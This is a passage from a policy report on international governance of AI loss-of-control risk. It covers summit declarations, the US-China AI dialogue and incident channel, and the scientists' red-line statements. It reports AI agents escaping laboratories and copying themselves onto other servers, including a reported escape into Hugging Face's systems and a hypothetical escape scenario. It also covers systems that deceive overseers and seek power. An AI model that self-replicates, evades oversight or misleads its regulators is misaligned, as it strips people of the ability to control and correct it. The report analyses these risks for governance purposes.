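However, precise wording has not driven away sovereignty-minded governments in general. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all joined the Seoul ministers' statement. Kenya and South Africa, both founding members of WAICO, signed the Call for Control, which asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. Their signatures are the best evidence of common ground in any of these texts, because the Call includes a possible form of checking. The evidence is weaker than it could be because neither country has a frontier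 laboratory that would be checked.

The sceptic has a stronger case about action, and the Paris Call is a good test of it because no sovereignty-first great power was there to weaken the text. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, so the commitment covers the laboratory stage, which the Council of Europe convention largely exempts. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. They also agreed to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

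On incident alerts, though, the signatories only "recognize the value of" better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Even France, Britain, Canada and Japan, which are on good terms, did not promise to warn each other by a deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Stanciuc also counted only six governments and ten companies among the signatories. Governments therefore tend to avoid firm promises whoever takes part, not only when China is included.

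The United States has been about as reluctant as China. It signed neither of the texts on control in late 2026, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The split over these texts was mainly between these two countries, which host most frontier development, and a mixed group of others, including Norway, Kenya and Bahrain. The prospect of limits on a country's own laboratories explains that split better than sovereignty and rights do.

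The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, so some of the most important laboratories have promised shutdown mechanisms even though their government has not. No Chinese company signed, nor did Google or Meta.

This evidence comes from seven texts, which different hosts wrote for different groups of countries. A missing signature may mean that a government objected, that its leader was busy or that it was not asked to sign. The Call for Control remains open for endorsement, so it gives slightly better evidence about China than a declaration signed at a single meeting. On balance, the texts suggest common ground on wording, at least among the many countries that have been asked to sign, but very little agreement on commitments.

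### A global framework and a Manchester Compact

Two proposals in November 2026 would return the subject to larger groups. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks to be created within a year, backed by independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

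The Bridgetown summit also showed what a bargain with developing countries might include. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Together, these proposals are close to what China has been asking for, and they do not require anyone to share the huge clusters used to train frontier models.

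Guterres's proposal has two weaknesses. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor would have to persuade governments to negotiate faster than they usually do. "Independent oversight" is also ambiguous. China could accept a UN panel that reviewed what governments chose to report, but it would be much less likely to accept one that published findings about a named Chinese laboratory. Xinhua quoted no Chinese official in its report on the Barbados call. But China would find it awkward to reject the UN as a venue, since it insists that the UN should be the main channel.

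A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The core principle in the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". This is close to Xi Jinping's phrase that AI should be "always under human control". Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

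Agreement would be hard to reach in the G20, because it works by consensus and its members include China, the United States, India, Russia and the EU. A Compact that all of them accepted would be the first text since Bletchley to unite China, the EU, the United States and India on loss of control. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) therefore argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

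Fu Cong's Security Council statement, made two months before the Compact, is the best available guide to how China might respond to it. Incident reporting could fit the cross-border mechanisms he asked for. China might also agree to independent checks, as might the United States, if the evaluator had to be independent of the company but could answer to the company's own government. Both would probably refuse if the evaluator had to be independent of that government as well. Fu would also want something on access to technology, which would revive the argument over export controls.

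Britain faces another difficulty in writing a demanding text. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the country's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Governments can promise to keep AI under control, but nobody can yet tell them with confidence how to do it. A duty to test systems and report failures is therefore more realistic than a duty to keep them under control.

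### A test for the texts of 2027

Negotiators could find out which reading is right by changing one thing at a time. They could first offer the G20 a text that requires no action but includes the Seoul ministers' description of models that deceive people, evade oversight and copy themselves. If China signed, precise wording would not be the obstacle. If it refused, a request from its officials to delete "evade human oversight" would suggest that they disagree about the danger, whereas a request to add "in accordance with national conditions" would not.

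They could then add a single duty with a deadline. For example, each government might name a contact point by the end of 2027 and tell the others within five days of learning that a model had copied itself out of a laboratory in its territory. Companies already have the same five-day limit under the EU's Code. The duty would require governments to share an embarrassing fact but not to allow inspections.

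If China signed the description but rejected the deadline, the sceptic would have a much stronger case. If European governments also rejected the deadline, the problem would be a general reluctance to make firm commitments. And if China accepted the deadline but the United States removed it, non-interference could hardly be the main obstacle.

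## What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for warnings about AI incidents, without waiting for the G20 to take up the issue. The agreement is the most specific result so far of official talks that began in 2024. The United States does not currently champion the rights-first position, so the talks do not show directly whether Brussels and Beijing could agree. They still matter because companies in the two countries build most frontier AI. A rule on loss of control that both governments accepted would therefore cover most of the laboratories where loss of control might begin.

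The two governments usually publish separate accounts of their meetings. If a point appears in both, each government has publicly accepted it. A point that only one side reports may still be true, but the other side has not publicly committed to it.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while China said it had objected to American restrictions on technology.

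Analysts disagree about why the talks achieved so little. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead blames both governments for relying on generalist diplomats and security staff, who lacked technical capacity and had no authority over frontier models. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two governments also had different aims, with Beijing seeing the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as with earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If Beijing mainly wanted a calmer relationship, holding the talks was enough to achieve much of its aim.

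In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. Asia Society, writing before the September 2026 summit, called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The Lima statement is narrow. If a president ordered a strike because an AI system had falsely detected incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision. The statement also required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Still, two nuclear powers reached a common position on human control without having to comment on each other's political systems.

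The Geneva channel did not continue under the new administration in Washington. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on the subject.

### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House published a fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), but Asia Society notes that Washington issued no matching statement on the AI dialogue.

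American officials talked about a protocol instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish one on AI safety, and could hold such talks because the United States was "in the lead", as CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports. The protocol was meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Bessent expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, but the first AI session that either government has reported came about 18 weeks later.

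A dialogue and a protocol are compatible, and officials may have emphasised the part they preferred. But a protocol against terrorists and criminals addresses misuse, and would do little about a system that escapes its developers' control.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the first AI commitment of Trump's second term that both governments put in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which lists AI seventh of eight items. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI.

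| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | Exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
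| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts are so similar that officials probably negotiated them together. An exchange in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one, though the difference may just be loose drafting.

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence" (SI), while researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Only the US side makes this claim, and the Chinese text of the agreement contradicts it by using "AI" throughout. The mismatch is harmless as long as everyone knows that the words refer to the same technology, but an official who took "SI incident" literally might not report an escaped agent of ordinary ability.

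Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or mentions loss of control. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which kinds of incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In the same week, the two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

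Both texts refer to the "next" exchange because officials had already held one. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place within the trade talks that preceded the summit. In Geneva, the National Security Council and the State Department had led for the Americans. Bessent now has a leading role because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations he runs. His closeness to the president helps, but Asia Society doubts that his small staff can easily coordinate the many agencies that want a say. The arrangement also goes against the advice to keep AI safety apart from trade, since a tariff dispute could now delay a meeting about runaway agents.

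### From detection to reply

Elmgren and Koh published the most detailed public design for an incident channel in the months before the September agreement. They want it to cover malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and unintended cross-border effects, with hostile acts by either state handled separately. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response", which excludes gradual problems such as a model becoming less reliable.

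On the American side, they suggest the State Department as host, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing frontier models. On the Chinese side, the hosts could be the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China. Suppose an agent escapes from an American laboratory and copies itself to rented servers in several countries. Under this design, the channel might run as follows:

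1. The company detects the escape and tells CAISI.
2. CAISI and the State Department decide whether the event is serious enough to count as an incident.
3. The State Department sends a factual notice on a standard form, perhaps describing what the agent is doing and how to recognise it. The notice does not assign blame or share intelligence.
4. The Chinese Foreign Ministry passes the notice to technical staff at the Cyberspace Administration, who look for copies on Chinese servers.
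5. China acknowledges the notice, reports what it has found and asks questions. The two offices stay in touch until people have contained the agent.

The first step is weak because CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and a company that feared embarrassment might keep quiet for several days. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic systems for reporting incidents are underdeveloped, but they want to start building the channel now because it will take time.

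The definition of an incident is also strict. The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems would probably not have met it, since people contained the agents without a large-scale response. Elmgren and Koh also propose regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working, and officials could have discussed the case there. Those exchanges might be more useful than the emergency notices, because both sides could learn from small failures before a large one.

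The channel would have to be faster than what exists. According to Elmgren and Koh, the telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, by which time an agent could have spread widely. Political anger has also left calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline unanswered, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts for this reason, although they concede that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks.

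Rights-first states might object to the Cyberspace Administration, which also oversees online censorship. The proposed definition offers some protection, because a banned opinion does not endanger life or property in the way it requires. If the Chinese office reported one anyway, the Americans could ignore the notice.

IAPS has also proposed a standing forum to go with such a channel. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea, as one model. They conclude that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

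### Voluntary notices or binding ones

Elmgren and Koh want notices to be voluntary and the channel to impose no enforceable commitments. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, asks for more in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), citing a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. One might have expected China to prefer the voluntary approach, since it leaves each government free to decide what to disclose.

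The article says that the two countries should first work out what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control (严重失控). They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail. The article mentions models that escape, and calls for constraints to deal with a side that fails to report.

This is the most direct sign that people close to the Chinese negotiators have the same danger in mind as Western safety researchers, but it is not official policy, and some of the list may be the writer's own. A deadline would also bind the United States more often at first, because American companies have the more capable models and probably more incidents to report. Still, if Chinese officials asked for a deadline in the talks, it would be hard to argue that non-interference prevents Beijing from making firm promises about AI.

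### Does the channel work?

There is no public evidence that the channel is operating. On 10 November, about six weeks after the summit, Bessent was still describing it as being established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments could have set it up quietly, but they would have little reason to keep an emergency channel secret.

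It is just as unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent expected officials to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after that meeting, the Chinese news service Caixin still described the exchange as due that month, in a caption to an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened.

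Bureaucratic weakness may explain some of the delay. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people with authority over frontier models are not the people who understand them. CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job in April 2026, and officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publishing its test results. China has no clearly empowered body for evaluating frontier risks either. A warning could therefore reach officials who do not understand it or who cannot order anyone to act on it.

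### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Xi called on the two countries to strengthen coordination against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump wanted more cooperation in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention the incident channel or a date for the dialogue.

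Xinhua left out Trump's objection to international rules. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. His administration has taken a similar position all year. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi in February, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But he agreed to the channel with China that same month. Washington evidently objects more to rules written by a large group of countries than to making any promises at all.

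China takes almost the opposite view and wants the UN to remain the main channel for global AI governance. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson said this when asked whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework, and added that China was willing to keep talking to the Americans. Both governments therefore accept two-way talks, but these exclude the EU and countries like Kenya that an accident might affect.

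The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement. If China confirmed it, it would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons.

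Bessent described the understanding in two ways. He first spoke of human involvement in "any" military decisions, then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions. The first version would bar a drone from choosing its own target without a human being involved, while the second would probably allow it if a person had ordered the operation. Without a published text, neither government can hold the other to either version. Involvement is also a weaker requirement than control, since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved in every decision but has little time to examine each one.

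In the same interview, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

### Narrow agreements between states

The record is easier to judge by the three levels of agreement: wording, undertaking and checking.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | From one side only | Highest level both accepted |
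|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI took place | American concern about Chinese misuse; Chinese complaints about restrictions | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing significant | Wording |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No common text on AI | China: a dialogue. Bessent: a protocol | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | White House: agreement on the term "super intelligence" | Undertaking |
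| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Apparently nothing new on AI | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions | None confirmed |

Neither of the agreements published by both governments mentions human rights or requires a change in domestic law. They cover relations between the two states, such as who may decide to use nuclear weapons and how one government warns the other. A sovereignty-first government can accept them without letting anyone comment on its laws. A rights-first government with the modest position could also accept them, but one with the stricter position could not accept any part of them.

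Trump's lack of interest in international rules cannot fully explain this pattern, because Biden, who was readier to criticise China on human rights, agreed to an equally narrow statement in Lima. A less flattering explanation is that both governments agree to whatever demands least of them. Exchanging views commits them to very little, and a channel without a duty to report leaves each free to stay silent. The record fits both explanations, since the narrow matters have also been the ones that required little of either government.

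The topics now proposed for discussion differ in how much they would affect domestic law. Bessent mentioned testing before release. Abiri proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. An expert whom China Daily identifies as Teng lists model safety testing among the shared risks suited to cooperation, and calls such cooperation "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. The two governments could compare test methods and still write their own rules, but agreeing on what developers must do would affect domestic law and require companies to spend time and money.

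Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to begin with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, reaching loss of control only "in the most optimistic scenario". That may be slightly too pessimistic. If someone on the other side answered, an incident channel could carry a warning about an escaped AI agent before the governments agreed on anything else about loss of control.

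Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report suggests they will have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, but lists no pending decision on AI. A date for the missing exchange, or the names of the offices that will respond on the channel, would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control.

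## What unofficial dialogues have settled and whether governments listened

Chinese and American experts had been discussing AI and security for more than four years before their governments first did so in Geneva. Experts cannot bind a state, but a text signed by people from both sides gives officials some idea of what the other side might accept. Two series of unofficial talks have left the fullest public record. One is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants, mostly scientists, publish joint statements on extreme risks. The other, run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), mainly involves national security specialists.

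### Five statements by scientists

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. They and 15 others signed a statement, which appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from CHAI, Russell's research centre. The group has met four times since.

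| Meeting | Main demands | Rights | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of powerful models, outside audits, immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines | "Appropriate norms and values" | Domestic regulation, with international coordination |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines | Absent | Access to world markets depends on an international audit of domestic rules |
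| Venice, September 2024 | Incident reporting, safety cases, early-warning thresholds | Absent | Domestic authorities first, then an international body |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety from developers, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design | Human wellbeing, in general terms | An international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | Testing before release, access controls and shared warnings against cyber and biological attacks | "Appropriate safeguards for user privacy" | Each leading jurisdiction builds its own capacity to test models |

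The Beijing meeting produced the best-known list. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
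- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The lines on copying, power and deception describe loss of control in much the same terms as the EU's Code of Practice. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council.

They also accepted a demand to make a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether its AI rules met global standards. A government that failed the audit could lose much of its export trade in AI. This goes well beyond anything Beijing has proposed, and Chinese officials would probably call it coercion if Washington suggested it.

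The Venice meeting is the most useful for testing the rights-first side. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), as did Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European standards committee on AI. Yet the statement does not mention human rights. Robinson's signature suggests that a committed defender of rights can hold the modest position that a safety agreement need only avoid excusing violations. But according to IDAIS, she and the policymakers joined on the second day, after the scientists' main discussions, so she may have had little say over the wording.

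Leaving rights out of a statement can also hide a difference over values. The English text from Ditchley Park says AI systems must be aligned with "appropriate norms and values". The Chinese text says 社会规范与价值观 ("social norms and values"), which a Chinese regulator could easily read as including the Communist Party's.

In Shanghai, the scientists said that some existing systems showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They had previously treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. Two staff members of CAICT, the research academy under China's industry ministry, and a researcher at Anthropic signed the statement.

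The London meeting then turned to AI-driven attacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Bengio, Yao and Zhang: preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") gives the full statement, which mentions loss of control only as one of the risks ahead. The scientists wanted developers to verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous models and to monitor those users for misuse. The scientists also asked for privacy safeguards, presumably because these measures would involve watching users.

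### What Brookings and Tsinghua discuss

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026). They began with military AI. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl report in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Brookings, April 2024) that both teams accepted that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao now lists loss of control among the subjects of the two countries' unofficial talks, along with cyberattacks and biological risks.

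Much of the work has been on vocabulary. The teams began by comparing the two governments' published definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", which shows where officials might misunderstand each other. They did not try to negotiate common definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has grown twice since it first appeared. At the Munich round in February 2025, each side defined nine terms from a list of 20 related to AI risk, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the purpose was partly to understand "why we define things differently".

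In early 2026 members of both teams published essays on misuse by non-state actors. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposes common safety guidelines for releasing models, shared information about people who try to misuse them, and emergency communication channels. The guidelines would prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker picks the country whose models have the weakest safeguards. Qi Haotian, of the Chinese team, replied that the two countries could cooperate on specific dangers without a "broader consensus on political values or domestic development models". Zheng Lefeng, of the same team, doubted that cooperation between two countries would be enough, since AI spreads much more easily than nuclear material.

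Qi Haotian's condition is nearly the same as the argument for a narrow agreement, though it is easier to meet for misuse by outsiders than for a failure in a government's own companies. Sharing information about misuse also raises a rights problem that the essays do not address. Chan's list of information to share includes prompts and the possible identities of suspects, so Beijing could name a dissident as a suspect.

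### Singapore and the European gap

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) involved a wider group, with more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to the Singapore government's account, *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They agreed on what scientists should study but did not address what governments should do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which CAICT contributed, has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control.

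A research agenda suits both blocs because each country can pursue it at home. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has signed several of the IDAIS statements, suggested something similar in Shanghai in 2025. According to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, he wanted each country to do its own "sovereign research" on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone. This approach would require very little compromise of principle from either side, but it would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

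Talks between European and Chinese experts have a much thinner record. In 2025 Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched a research network on AI governance, AIR Net (2025). In July that year, participants from China, Europe and the Americas discussed early warning and crisis coordination at a workshop in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The organisers did not allow anyone to attribute remarks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Europeans brought up rights.

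Experts who discuss both rights and loss of control tend to list them separately. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on discussions in Athens in 2025 that produced seven areas for red lines, among them loss of control and "human rights & justice". The specific proposals had notable support but not full consensus, and it is unclear whether any Chinese experts took part. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also names both human rights violations and the difficulty of keeping control. Zeng, who sits on a Chinese government committee on AI governance, supported it, so at least one Chinese expert with government ties accepts a text that names both dangers.

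### From Venice to an official Chinese document

The clearest trace of IDAIS wording is in a document presented in February 2025 at the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Several passages in the document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, closely resemble the statement that scientists signed in Venice five months earlier.

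| Subject | Venice statement | Chinese launch document |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Cooperation "is achievable despite geopolitical tensions" | Countries show "strong willingness toward cooperation", "despite geopolitical tensions" |
| Safety institutes | "Advance testing, research and standards-setting" | "Accelerate evaluation, research, and standard setting" |
| Red lines | "Build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | "Establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
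| Warning | "Early-warning thresholds" | "Early warning thresholds" |
| Enforcement | Independent audits, and market access conditional on compliance | Absent |
| United Nations | Absent | "The central platform for governance consultations" |
| Developing countries | Absent | Help with infrastructure, testing and governance |

The most likely explanation for so many similar phrases is that some of the same people worked on both texts, since Yao and Xue were leading figures in the association and had both signed in Venice. In July 2025 an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed that institutions had set up the association with government support. The phrases had therefore reached a body that represents China abroad, but they had not entered Chinese law.

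The drafters kept the description of the danger and the idea of red lines but dropped the audits and penalties. They also added the UN's central role and help for poorer countries, both standard elements of Chinese diplomacy. Even the thresholds are weaker in the Chinese text, which provides only for early warning (预警) about systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. These changes are consistent with the pattern in the summit texts.

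### Sequence without cause

Other apparent traces of the Beijing statement are less convincing. Ministers in Seoul agreed to work on risk thresholds about ten weeks after it, and the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* refers to "red lines". But AI companies were already using thresholds in their safety policies, and China did not sign the ministers' text. Six months after the Beijing statement, the Chinese standards committee TC260 warned of AI that replicates itself and seeks power. But it left out deception, which it would probably have included if it had been copying the Beijing list.

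Some official language predates the dialogue that might seem to have inspired it. China's UN ambassador called for a "stop button" in July 2023, three months before the scientists at Ditchley Park asked for rapid shutdown procedures. Xi Jinping's formula that AI should be "always under human control" appears in ethical norms that an advisory body to China's science ministry published in 2021. Singer and colleagues note that Xue chaired that body. Experts may well have influenced Chinese policy here, but they did so within China, before IDAIS existed.

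Access to leaders is easier to document than influence over them. The day after signing the Beijing red lines, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organisers' account, and the officials may have been enthusiastic out of politeness. Hinton met a member of the Politburo in Shanghai in 2025, but Concordia AI notes that the official summaries do not say which risks they discussed.

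Zheng Nanning, an engineer who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that self-improving systems could escape human control. He did not sign any of the IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025. Concern about loss of control can evidently reach people close to the Chinese leadership by routes other than IDAIS.

Governments may also influence the dialogues. The London scientists took up misuse by non-state actors in April 2026, a month before Scott Bessent proposed a US-China protocol on the same subject. The scientists might have anticipated what governments would accept, or they and Bessent might have been reacting to the same models, which had recently become much better at hacking.

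In Europe the link is more direct. Bengio signed all five IDAIS statements and helped draft the EU's Code, which covers some of the same dangers. But he was worried about these dangers before IDAIS began and would probably have raised them in Brussels anyway.

### Did the talks prepare Geneva?

MacCarthy and Schonander write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) that the Brookings and Tsinghua talks "helped lay the groundwork" for the first official meeting in May 2024. An article on the website China-US Focus also credits unofficial talks with laying a foundation for official dialogue. Hass and Kahl, writing shortly before the meeting, said only that the teams had kept their work quiet partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. No official on either side appears to have said publicly that the talks had this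 effect.

The claim does not fit well with what happened in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military AI, but Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS says it covered technological risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern. Good preparation should also have prevented the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats.

The Lima statement of November 2024 is a better candidate for a case in which governments listened. In it, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months earlier, Hass and Kahl had published almost the same principle as common ground between the two teams. But the United States had already committed to it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the talks cannot have persuaded Washington. At most they showed American officials that Beijing might agree, or gave Chinese officials time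 to get used to the idea. Either would still be useful, though such help rarely leaves a public record.

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of Chan's proposals, but several other groups had suggested the same thing, and the attack on Hugging Face had given both governments a new reason to act. The glossary seems to have had less effect. After seven years of expert work on shared terms, the two governments published different names for the technology and did not define an incident.

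### Objections, and the Pugwash precedent

Sceptics can fairly object that the participants are self-selected, since people who think loss of control is far-fetched rarely sign statements about it. The two series also overlap, which makes their agreement less impressive. Fu Ying leads Tsinghua CISS and signed three of the IDAIS statements. The Berggruen Institute helped to fund the Brookings talks and co-hosted IDAIS in Venice.

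Agreement can also hide disputes that a treaty would have to settle. When Fu announced the Chinese association, she argued that open-source models are safer in some ways because outsiders can find their faults. Singer and colleagues describe this as a direct challenge to Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risks from openly releasing powerful models. China has many of the leading open-source developers, so a rule on such releases would affect it more than most countries.

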